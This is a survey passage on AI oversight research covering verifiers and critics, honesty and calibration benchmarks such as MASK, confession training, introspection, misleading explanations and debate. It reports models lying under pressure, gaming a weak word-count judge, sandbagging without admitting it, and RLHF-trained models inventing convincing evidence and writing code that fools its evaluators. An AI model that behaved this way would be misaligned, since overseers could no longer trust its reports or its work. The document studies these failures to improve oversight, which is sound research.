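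One proposal is to build checkers only for properties that companies have little commercial reason to train for, such as whether a safety report leaves out an unfavourable test. Reinforcement learning mostly improves what the checker measures, so a generator trained with this checker should mainly get better at complete reporting. Some indirect evidence suggests that gains from a checker don't spread to other kinds of task. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026), a model trained with a verifier on questions with images improved its accuracy on new questions in one mathematics benchmark from 65.0% to 73.0%. On a benchmark covering many subjects, the same method lowered accuracy on new questions by an average of 1.42 points across six setups.

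There is also evidence against this proposal. When OpenAI trained a model for traits such as honesty and caution, its scores in science and software engineering also rose. No one seems to have tested the proposal directly by training a checker for a property that the market doesn't reward and then measuring the effect on research ability.

Another proposal is to use a separate model as the checker and keep it out of the generator's training. Theory suggests that such a checker need not be a good generator. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for checkers that score an answer using a language model's own probabilities. Such a model can learn to separate right answers from wrong ones while its probability of producing a right answer rises by at most a constant factor. If that factor were 10, a model that started with one right answer per billion attempts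 would still need about 100 million attempts to produce one. In a small experiment, models learned to check, with at least 98% accuracy on new cases, whether a proposed route visits every point in a network once and returns to its start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one.

A separate checker can still improve a generator that never trains on its scores. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a verifier to find faults without an answer key by having it imitate reports it had written when it could see one. A fixed generator then used the verifier's comments to revise its answers for up to 20 rounds. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the generator scored 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. A generator four times as large scored 17.8% without a verifier. On the hardest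 science questions, the trained verifier raised the small generator's score from 1.5% to 21.0%.

Keeping the verifier out of training does prevent a lasting improvement in the generator, though perhaps not a large one. Wu and Raghunathan took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further with the verifier's comments. Its accuracy on hard problems, with no verifier present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. But a generator that trained on its own comments did almost as well. Average accuracy over two sets of problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8% with the generator's own comments, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier's. In this experiment, reserving the better checker for overseers would have lowered the generator's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

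The evidence therefore supports this proposal only in part. The proposal prevents the checker from improving the generator through training, and it should stop the generator from learning to exploit the checker's mistakes. That second benefit is also a reason to keep chains of thought out of training scores. But the developer could still use the checker to choose and revise the generator's work. Preventing that would require a rule, which another developer with the same checker could ignore.

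Another proposal is to train critics to inform people rather than to raise a generator's scores. Some results suggest that these goals differ. When Xi and colleagues rewarded their smaller critic only for accurate verdicts, its verdict accuracy on MATH rose from 66.5% to 78.7%, but the accuracy of the generator's revised answers rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. Wu and Raghunathan also found that training a verifier on verdicts alone barely helped revision. But developers need accurate verdicts to choose among many attempts, so such a critic would still be useful for research. People also need reasons they can check, and training on verdicts does not directly reward those.

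Kim and colleagues' work suggests that critics can be tailored to a particular reader, although all the readers in it were models. A critic trained for a Llama generator with 3 billion weights still gave a Qwen generator with 8 billion 63% of the gain it got from a critic trained for it, so critiques written for people would probably also help models. CriticGPT is the closest example of a critic trained for people, because its rewards came from programmers' ratings. No one seems to have compared how much it helps reviewers with how much it helps a generator. If the reviewers' ratings also train the next model, a critic that helps them judge better improves the generator too.

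## Honesty and calibration as abilities or as dispositions

A critic model that finds a flaw but reports that the work is sound does not help an overseer. Overseers can rely on a model's reports only if the model has the relevant facts and tends to state them. Having the facts is an ability, something the model can do when a task calls for it, while stating them is a disposition, something it tends to do even when another answer would score better. The distinction affects whether oversight skills can be advanced separately, because training a disposition may add little to general research ability, while training an ability probably adds more.

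### Four kinds of report

Suppose an AI agent finishes a programming task and reports that all the tests passed. Accuracy is a match between the report and the world. Honesty is a match between the report and what the agent internally holds to be true. That gives four cases:

| | The agent holds that the tests passed | The agent holds that the tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests passed | Accurate and honest | Accurate but dishonest |
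| The tests failed | Inaccurate but honest | Inaccurate and dishonest |

An overseer who checks the facts will catch both honest mistakes and false claims made knowingly, but they need different remedies. If the agent misread the test results, showing it the log may be enough. If it read the log correctly and claimed success anyway, more information won't help. The hardest report to notice is one that is accurate but dishonest, as when an agent wrongly concludes that the tests failed, claims they passed, and happens to be right. That report would pass a fact-check, but the agent's next report deserves no more trust than one from an agent caught lying.

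A model often has a degree of confidence rather than a settled view. When a calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. A model can be miscalibrated because its internal estimate is wrong or because it misreports that estimate. If a model states 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time, its internal estimate might be 95%, or it might be 60% and the model overstates it because confident answers score better, and the overseer sees the same number in both cases.

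### What it means for a model to believe something

All this assumes that a model has beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the *Safetywashing* study, gives a working definition of belief. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked, and should also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks how to get to the capital.

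One objection is that this definition ignores what happens inside the model. If a developer trained a model to deny some historical event in every setting, the denial would count as the model's belief, and repeating it would count as honest. The method can detect a lie only when the model's answer changes under pressure.

Another objection is that a language model can write in many voices, so its answers to a neutral question and under pressure may both be performances, with no fact about which one it believes. This may be right, but it matters less for oversight than for philosophy. Even if the neutral answer isn't a belief, an overseer still wants to know whether the model's statements change when there is something to gain from changing them.

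Ren and colleagues accept that people disagree about whether models have beliefs in the human sense. To support a weaker sense of belief, they cite a model trained on the board game Othello that keeps an internal record of the board, and Llama 2 models that represent places and dates in a structured way. They also found that larger models answer related questions more consistently. This evidence suggests that models store information about the world and use it across tasks, so it makes sense to speak of a model contradicting its own information. It doesn't show that any particular false sentence is a lie.

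### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). People wrote a pressure prompt for each example, a realistic request that gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. The request might be for a press statement or grant proposal that would read better with a false figure.

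The test then works like this:

1. The model answers the pressure prompt, and the researchers record its statement.
2. They ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
3. A second model converts each response into a definite value for the proposition, such as "above 5%", or marks it as non-committal.
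4. A program compares the values. If the statement contradicts the belief, the response is a lie. If the belief contradicts the known answer, the model is inaccurate.

The researchers left out plainly fictional requests, matters of opinion, and prompts that offered new evidence, because new evidence might change the belief itself. The test covers only false statements, so a model does not lose marks for leaving out an awkward fact. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their lying labels agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

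Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the best-known ones, the share of examples on which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. None was openly honest on more than 46% of examples, because models often evaded the question. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive answers count the same as honest ones, and a model that evaded every question would score 100%.

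Larger models were more accurate but did not lie less. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with the honesty score. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because a model without a consistent belief cannot lie by the benchmark's definition, and small models have fewer consistent beliefs. Suppose a small model has beliefs on 40 of 100 propositions and lies on 20 of those (50%), while a large model has beliefs on 90 and lies on 36 (40%). The small model scores 80 and the large one 64, although the large model is honest more often when it has a belief. Researchers now often also report a normalised score, which counts only the cases where the model has an identifiable belief.

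More fundamentally, the benchmark may not measure what overseers care about. In some examples the model misleads the user, but in others the user asks it to write something that misleads someone else. A model that writes dishonest press statements on request might still report its own failures truthfully to its developer. The researchers also assumed an intention to mislead, which they built into the scenarios and did not test for.

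### Later scores

Newer models vary widely in honesty. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for a coding model from Meta and similar scores for most of its comparison models, but 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a study that used the MASK method and found that models of similar size and accuracy differed greatly in honesty. It attributes the differences to how developers built and trained the models, and warns that stronger reasoning may make deception more sophisticated.

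MASK scores from different developers are hard to compare because the test keeps changing. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses the original 1,000 questions, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) uses a modified version, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists one called MASK-Rectified. Companies also use "honesty" for several different measurements. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Anthropic reported separate rates for contradicting a belief under pressure and for correcting a user's false premise. It also reported large reductions in important omissions, which MASK does not cover, and only moderate gains in factual accuracy. A single honesty rate like the one in that headline means little without the name of the test.

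High scores may not carry over to longer tasks either. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had 12 models play a social game in which an impostor must deceive the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on MASK but did about as well as the average model when playing the impostor. The sample was too small to establish a relation in either direction. Deception is also allowed in a game, unlike in a report to an overseer.

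### Sycophancy

A user's opinion can also push a model toward sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what fits their views. One cause is training on human ratings. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them, and a reward model fitted to their choices will learn the same preference. Suppose raters pick the agreeable answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The formula that links choices to reward then gives the agreeable answer a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and reinforcement learning strengthens agreement on every topic.

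Deference to the user's opinion can cancel out the benefit of a good critic. A reviewer who starts with "this experiment looks fine to me" may get agreement from a model that would have found the flaw if asked neutrally. The reviewer can easily check for this by asking twice, once as a supporter of the experiment and once as a doubter. If the verdict changes to match the reviewer's stated opinion, the reviewer should give that verdict less weight. Some deference is reasonable, because the reviewer may have information that the model lacks, but the model should be able to identify the evidence that changed its answer.

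Sycophancy looks like a disposition because a model can often give the better answer when the question is worded neutrally. The *Safetywashing* correlations also showed that it doesn't go away with scale. Training against other kinds of dishonesty does not necessarily remove it. xAI found that training Grok 4.1 to be honest reduced lying, but Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* reports that the model's two versions still had sycophancy rates of 0.19 and 0.23 (lower is better).

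### Why training rewards guessing

Many false statements by language models are guesses rather than lies. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers in this field call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

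They trace these errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, text prediction, some facts follow no pattern the model could learn. If a birthday appears once in the training text, or never, a model that predicts well can only spread its probability over many dates, so when it has to write one, it will usually be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that the rate of such errors after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also prove more generally that a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid, apart from small correction terms, so a model that cannot recognise false dates will also produce them.

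Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine mark every answer as either right or wrong. Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model gets a higher expected score by always guessing.

Their remedy is to charge for errors and tell the model the price. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right expects

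*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points for answering, which is more than 0 only if *p* is above 75%. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.6, and at 60% it is −0.6. In general, if an error costs *L* points, answering pays when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). (The 2025 preprint prints a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The rule can greatly change how two models rank. In an invented example, both have a 95% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 30% chance on the other 40.

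| | Right | Wrong | Score if errors are free | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 69 | 31 | 69 | −24 |
| Answers only above 75% confidence | 57 | 3 | 57 | 48 |

A developer choosing by accuracy would release the model that answers everything. An overseer would prefer the other model, which makes 3 errors instead of 31 and identifies the 40 questions that need checking. The two models have identical knowledge, so they differ only in disposition.

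### What later training does to calibration

The first stage of training tends to produce good calibration because it penalizes overconfident predictions, but reinforcement learning can undo this calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options matched how often it was right. Afterwards they matched less well. Human ratings may also make calibration worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a fabricated answer can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance.

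GPT-4 dates from 2023, but newer models are also overconfident. In the version of their work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models on 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and says that it doesn't know if they disagree. The percentages below follow from their rounded scores, so they may be off by a point:

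| Model | Right, answering directly | Wrong, answering directly | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut errors by one-third to two-thirds but lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would not adopt it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved all four models' scores at every error penalty they tried. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

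These scores could be low because the models cannot tell how likely they are to be right, or because they can tell but answer anyway. The check uses only the model's own answers, so its success shows that the models had some information about their uncertainty that they did not use. But getting that information took two answers and a comparison, and a model may not be able to get it in a single attempt.

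Developers could train calibration directly by having the model state a confidence *c* and penalising it with the Brier score. If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is smallest when it states its true chance of being right (*c* = *p*). The model can easily learn to state its average accuracy every time, but to lower the penalty further it has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that does this well can also choose among its own research ideas.

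### Scoring a report only for honesty

A developer may also want a model to report when it broke an instruction or took a shortcut. Ordinary training discourages this, because admitting a fault can lower the model's score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this conflict. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

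Suppose a model has cheated on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that an admission showing the trick convinces the confession's judge 90% of the time, while a denial fools the judge 50% of the time. On average, the admission earns 0.9 and the denial 0.5, and the main reward, for the code, is the same either way. If the developer deducted a point from the main reward after each admission, admitting would earn a net −0.1 and the model would learn to deny. The method therefore depends on developers never lowering an answer's reward because of what the confession reveals.

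Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why the judge can be imperfect. A model that cheated can easily write an admission because it can point to how it cheated, and the judge can easily verify the admission because it has to check one stated fault instead of searching for all of them. This resembles the argument for critiques over verdicts, except that the critic is the model that did the work.

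OpenAI tested this by training a model against a weak judge that was poor at counting words. Asked to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. The judge accepted more and more wrong answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, and eventually the model admitted nearly every failure.

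Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This average includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 11% if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power and data.

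Most of the missed lapses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but it made a model that had behaved badly much more likely to name the failure instead of saying that it was unsure. The exception was sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. In many borderline cases, the trained model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below a score that would block its release.

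Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what the report asks about but not mention problems nobody thought to ask about. The experiments also do not establish what a model with a long-term reason to deceive its developers would do. The argument that admission is the easiest way to earn reward depends on the model having nothing to protect beyond that reward.

The failures suggest a simple way to separate a model's willingness to admit mistakes from its ability to notice them. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, notices 70, and admits 80% of those. Overseers hear about 56. If the model admitted every mistake it noticed, they would hear about 70, but further honesty training would not reveal the other 30. To find those, the model has to get better at noticing its errors, or someone else has to check its work.

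### How well models know their own conduct

Noticing an error may only require rereading the work, which any capable model could do. Introspection is more demanding, because the model must report on its own internal state or tendencies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, proposes four conditions for it. The report must be accurate and must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must be internal, so the model cannot infer the state by reading its earlier output. The model must also have some internal recognition of the state before putting it into words. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers taught it to say so fails the causal condition, even though the statement is true.

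Lindsey tested this with concept injection, in which the experimenter adds a pattern representing some concept to the model's internal activity, then asks the model whether it notices anything. Models could sometimes detect the change and name the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used a similar method while keeping the visible text fixed, and found that separate internal components affect whether a model reports a change and where it says the change occurred. These results are good evidence that some reports depend on internal states. But an injected concept is artificial, and a model that detects one may still be unable to report the actual cause of an ordinary answer.

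Behavioural experiments give mixed results. A standard test compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with a second model's predictions from the same evidence. If the second model does as well, the first has no privileged access to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites one study in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. In another study, models' stated judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that apparent self-knowledge there may mostly reflect similarity between models.

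Training may help models report on their own behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained models to report behaviours they had learned in earlier training, because their untrained reports of such behaviours are unreliable. The trained reports extended to behaviours quite different from those in the training examples, but the researchers leave open whether this is introspection in the strict sense. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* found that faithful self-reports lagged far behind task performance and then improved sharply, so for part of its training a model could make good decisions without being able to report how it made them.

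An overseer may not care whether a model's self-knowledge is privileged, as long as it is accurate. Privileged self-knowledge matters most when the cause of an answer leaves no trace in the output. For example, an outside reviewer can find a bug in a program but may not be able to tell that the programmer put it there on purpose.

### Whether developers can advance honesty separately

Several results suggest that they can. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) gives the most direct evidence. The researchers used examples that order a small Llama model to state falsehoods to choose which of its weights to alter. They then tested the altered model on 100 new questions, using three new wordings of the order to lie.

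| Version of the model | Clean false claims when told to lie |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.4% |
| Random edit of the same size | 66.5% |
| Told to be honest | 55.7% |
| Best alternative that steers the model's internal activity | 32.4% |
| Edited | 8.3% |

Editing the model raised its rate of correct answers under pressure from 32% to 92%. The edit supplied no facts, so the model must have had most of the answers already. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 1%, compared with 11% for steering. A similar edit worked less well in a related test on Gemma-3-4B, where it lowered the lying rate by only 4.5 points from 34.4%.

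*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar gain for a larger model. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes, raised the MASK honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were larger on questions about known facts than on statistics. Ren and colleagues had raised the scores of older Llama models by about 7 to 13 points, using honesty instructions or further training of internal representations.

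These results call for caution because a model can lose or gain some research ability while still predicting text almost as well as before. Honesty that developers teach through examples and rewards may also behave differently from honesty produced by a small edit. When OpenAI trained a model for several traits, including honesty, its science and software scores also rose.

Honest reporting could also speed up research directly. Suppose AI agents run 100 experiments for a capabilities team and report 20 failures as successes. Other agents then build on the false results until somebody discovers the mistake. Honest agents would prevent this wasted work, as much in capabilities research as in safety research. Nobody seems to have measured the benefit. It is probably smaller than the gain from better research ideas, but a company that uses thousands of agents would notice it.

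Another objection is that companies would work on honesty anyway, because customers dislike invented citations and false claims of success, so a special effort would add little. There is some support for this. In training, xAI uses a language model to judge how serious deceptive or sycophantic behaviour is and lowers the reward accordingly, and Anthropic advertises its models' honesty.

But the demand looks uneven. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, reports that xAI released its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, although the company's own limit was 50%. xAI said in the model card that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result was not a serious concern. Accuracy scores also still favour models that guess. Companies have the most reason to fix dishonesty that customers can see. They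 have less reason to train a model to admit that it cheated on a test during development, because such admissions help overseers a good deal but do little to sell subscriptions.

### Which parts are abilities

A practical way to tell a missing ability from a missing disposition is to ask the model the same question under different incentives. If neutral wording, a stated penalty for errors or a protected report brings out the right answer, the model had the ability but lacked the disposition. If the answer stays wrong under every incentive, the model probably lacks the ability, although a model that lied consistently would produce the same result.

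| Part of honest reporting | Mainly an ability or a disposition | Likely effect on research ability of improving it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a known fact under pressure | Disposition | Small |
| Disagreeing with a user who is wrong | Disposition | Small, though research teams would get better advice |
| Admitting a known shortcut | Disposition | Small, through less wasted work |
| Saying "I don't know" below a stated confidence | Both | Small if the model already has the information |
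| Telling its right answers from its wrong ones | Ability | Considerable, since it helps choose among ideas |
| Noticing its own mistakes | Ability | Considerable, since it helps correct the work |
| Reporting the internal causes of its behaviour | Ability, still unreliable | Unclear |

The estimates in the last column are judgements, since researchers have measured almost none of these effects. They suggest the dispositions are the better candidates for early work. General progress is likely to improve the abilities anyway, as it did for factual accuracy on MASK, but larger models did not become more honest without training for it. A model that is willing to report honestly but has poor self-knowledge will still give overseers sincere reports that are wrong, so overseers would need critics and verifiers to find the mistakes it doesn't notice.

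## Explanations that help people check answers and explanations that mislead them

An overseer who doubts a model's answer can ask for an explanation. The explanation may let the overseer catch a mistake that the model did not detect, but it may also just make the answer more convincing.

Suppose a model claims, correctly, that only one spacecraft has visited Uranus. It could explain that Voyager 2 flew past in January 1986 and that an encyclopaedia's list of missions to the planet contains no other visit, which a reader can check. Or it could explain that Uranus is so far away, and missions so expensive, that space agencies have rarely gone there. This sounds sensible, but it would equally support a false claim that no spacecraft has visited Uranus, or that two have.

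Odds make the difference precise. Once an explanation has convinced a reader, the odds that the answer is right are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(the explanation convinces the reader, if the answer is right) / P(the explanation convinces the reader, if the answer is wrong).

If a model is right 70% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right are 7 to 3. If its explanations convince the reader for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises those odds to 7 to 1, or a chance of about 88%. If they convince the reader for 90% of right and wrong answers alike, a convincing explanation leaves the chance at 70%.

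### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an assistant's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. An explanation can increase reliance without making it more appropriate. In this invented example, a reader judges 100 answers, half of them right:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 50 | 35 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 50 | 20 | 25 |
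| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 65 | 65 |

The explanations raise the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by 10 percentage points each, and the gain and loss cancel out. If 80 of the 100 answers were right and the acceptance rates changed in the same way, the number of correct judgements would rise from 68 to 74. As with Sudhir and colleagues' credulous judge, accepting everything would do better still, with 80 correct judgements. In general, if the assistant is right with probability *q* and both acceptance rates rise by *d*, accuracy changes by (2*q* − 1)*d*.

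Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at early studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the AI system alone would have done better than the person and the system together. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time.

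They therefore chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 people online, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive (the system was right 84% of the time) or answered logic questions from a law school admission test (65%). Some participants saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

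People working with the system did better than either alone, but explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the phrases that supported the answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer lowered accuracy when the system was wrong. Expert explanations did no better than the system's own, and showing the case for both answers when the system's confidence was low did not help either. Yet on beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these two-sided expert explanations called the system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, so a developer relying on user preferences would probably have kept the explanations.

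A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so its explanations could mislead people who are checking those answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online participants each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. ChatGPT wrote an explanation for each claim using ten Wikipedia passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

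| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| The Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| The passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, participants were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But participants given a wrong explanation did worse than those with no help. Presenting arguments on both sides removed this harm, but also much of the benefit. Weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, overall accuracy with two-sided arguments would be about 69%, lower than with the passages alone.

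Participants who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that a judge had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then said he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. This clue should become rarer as models improve.

### Training on people's approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can remove such clues without making the answers any better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two models of 7 billion weights. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models trained on human judgements. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded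 any program that passed the two simplest tests.

Evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes each and could run the code. After training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the work, but the models were right hardly any more often. The evaluators also approved more of the wrong answers:

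| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The passage model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its inventions were more believable, and it no longer switched from defending one option to defending the other within an answer. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on testing them, and the programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58%.

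The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not being lazy. The reward seems to have made the model misleading, because models rewarded for correctness misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems. But someone overseeing research would also have limited time for each result, and the work would be harder to judge.

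### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Each debater can win by exposing the other's bad arguments, so the judge does not have to find every flaw alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Each debate lasted three rounds, and a program marked every quotation that appeared in the story. Other judges questioned a consultant, a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a consultant, compared with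 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers. People who can read the story answer about 89% or more of the questions correctly.

The researchers made models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and use the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made language-model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. A consultant that could convince a judge of anything would leave the judge at 50% accuracy. In a debate, both sides became more persuasive, but the truthful side gained more.

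Khan and colleagues measured the truthful side's advantage on the Elo scale used for chess players. If a model's rating is *D* points higher when it argues for the truth than when it argues for the falsehood, the judge picks the true answer in a debate between two copies of the model with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)). That probability is 76% for an advantage of 200 points and 91% for 400 points.

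These results depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Earlier, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions.

Newer experiments with human judges have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate, so that knowledge they already had does not count as a benefit. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). When a single expert argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance. The paper also reports that the benefit of debate carried over to related subtopics, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%,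 had a p-value of 1.0 and is weak evidence for that claim.

The main result also warrants some caution. The debate judges started about ten points below the judges with a single expert, so part of their improvement may be a return to the average, and after the debate they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable. Khan and colleagues had found the same, and when they kept only the judgements with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. An overseer could accept those judgements and send the rest to an expert. In the newer study, weaker language models were poorer judges, and the effect of debate on them ranged from significant improvements to declines.

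Debate's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. A consultant that must argue for the wrong answer half the time is an artificially bad adviser, since the models people consult in practice choose their own answers and are usually right. *Confirmation bias* used this more realistic arrangement, called open consultancy, as its baseline. In both of its studies, people with extra assistance did no better overall than people who only questioned the model. As of July 2025, the researchers knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern model.

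Open consultancy is hard to beat on average accuracy when the consultant usually chooses the right answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 78% accuracy with consultancy in Khan and colleagues' experiment averaged 95% when the consultant argued for the right answer and 61% when it argued for the wrong one. If the consultant could choose which answer to defend and chose correctly 90% of the time, the judges would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 88% with debate. But they would still accept 39% of the wrong answers it defended. If the wrong answers are the dangerous ones, an overseer might reasonably prefer debate despite its lower average.

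*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tries to make the comparison fairer by not requiring models to argue for falsehoods. A stronger model gives an answer, and a weaker model judges that answer with or without a critic challenging it. Because the aim is to produce better training rewards, the results bear only indirectly on human judges. The paper also describes earlier work on four oversight games, where debate succeeded most often for a given gap in skill, but every method did worse as the system under oversight grew stronger.

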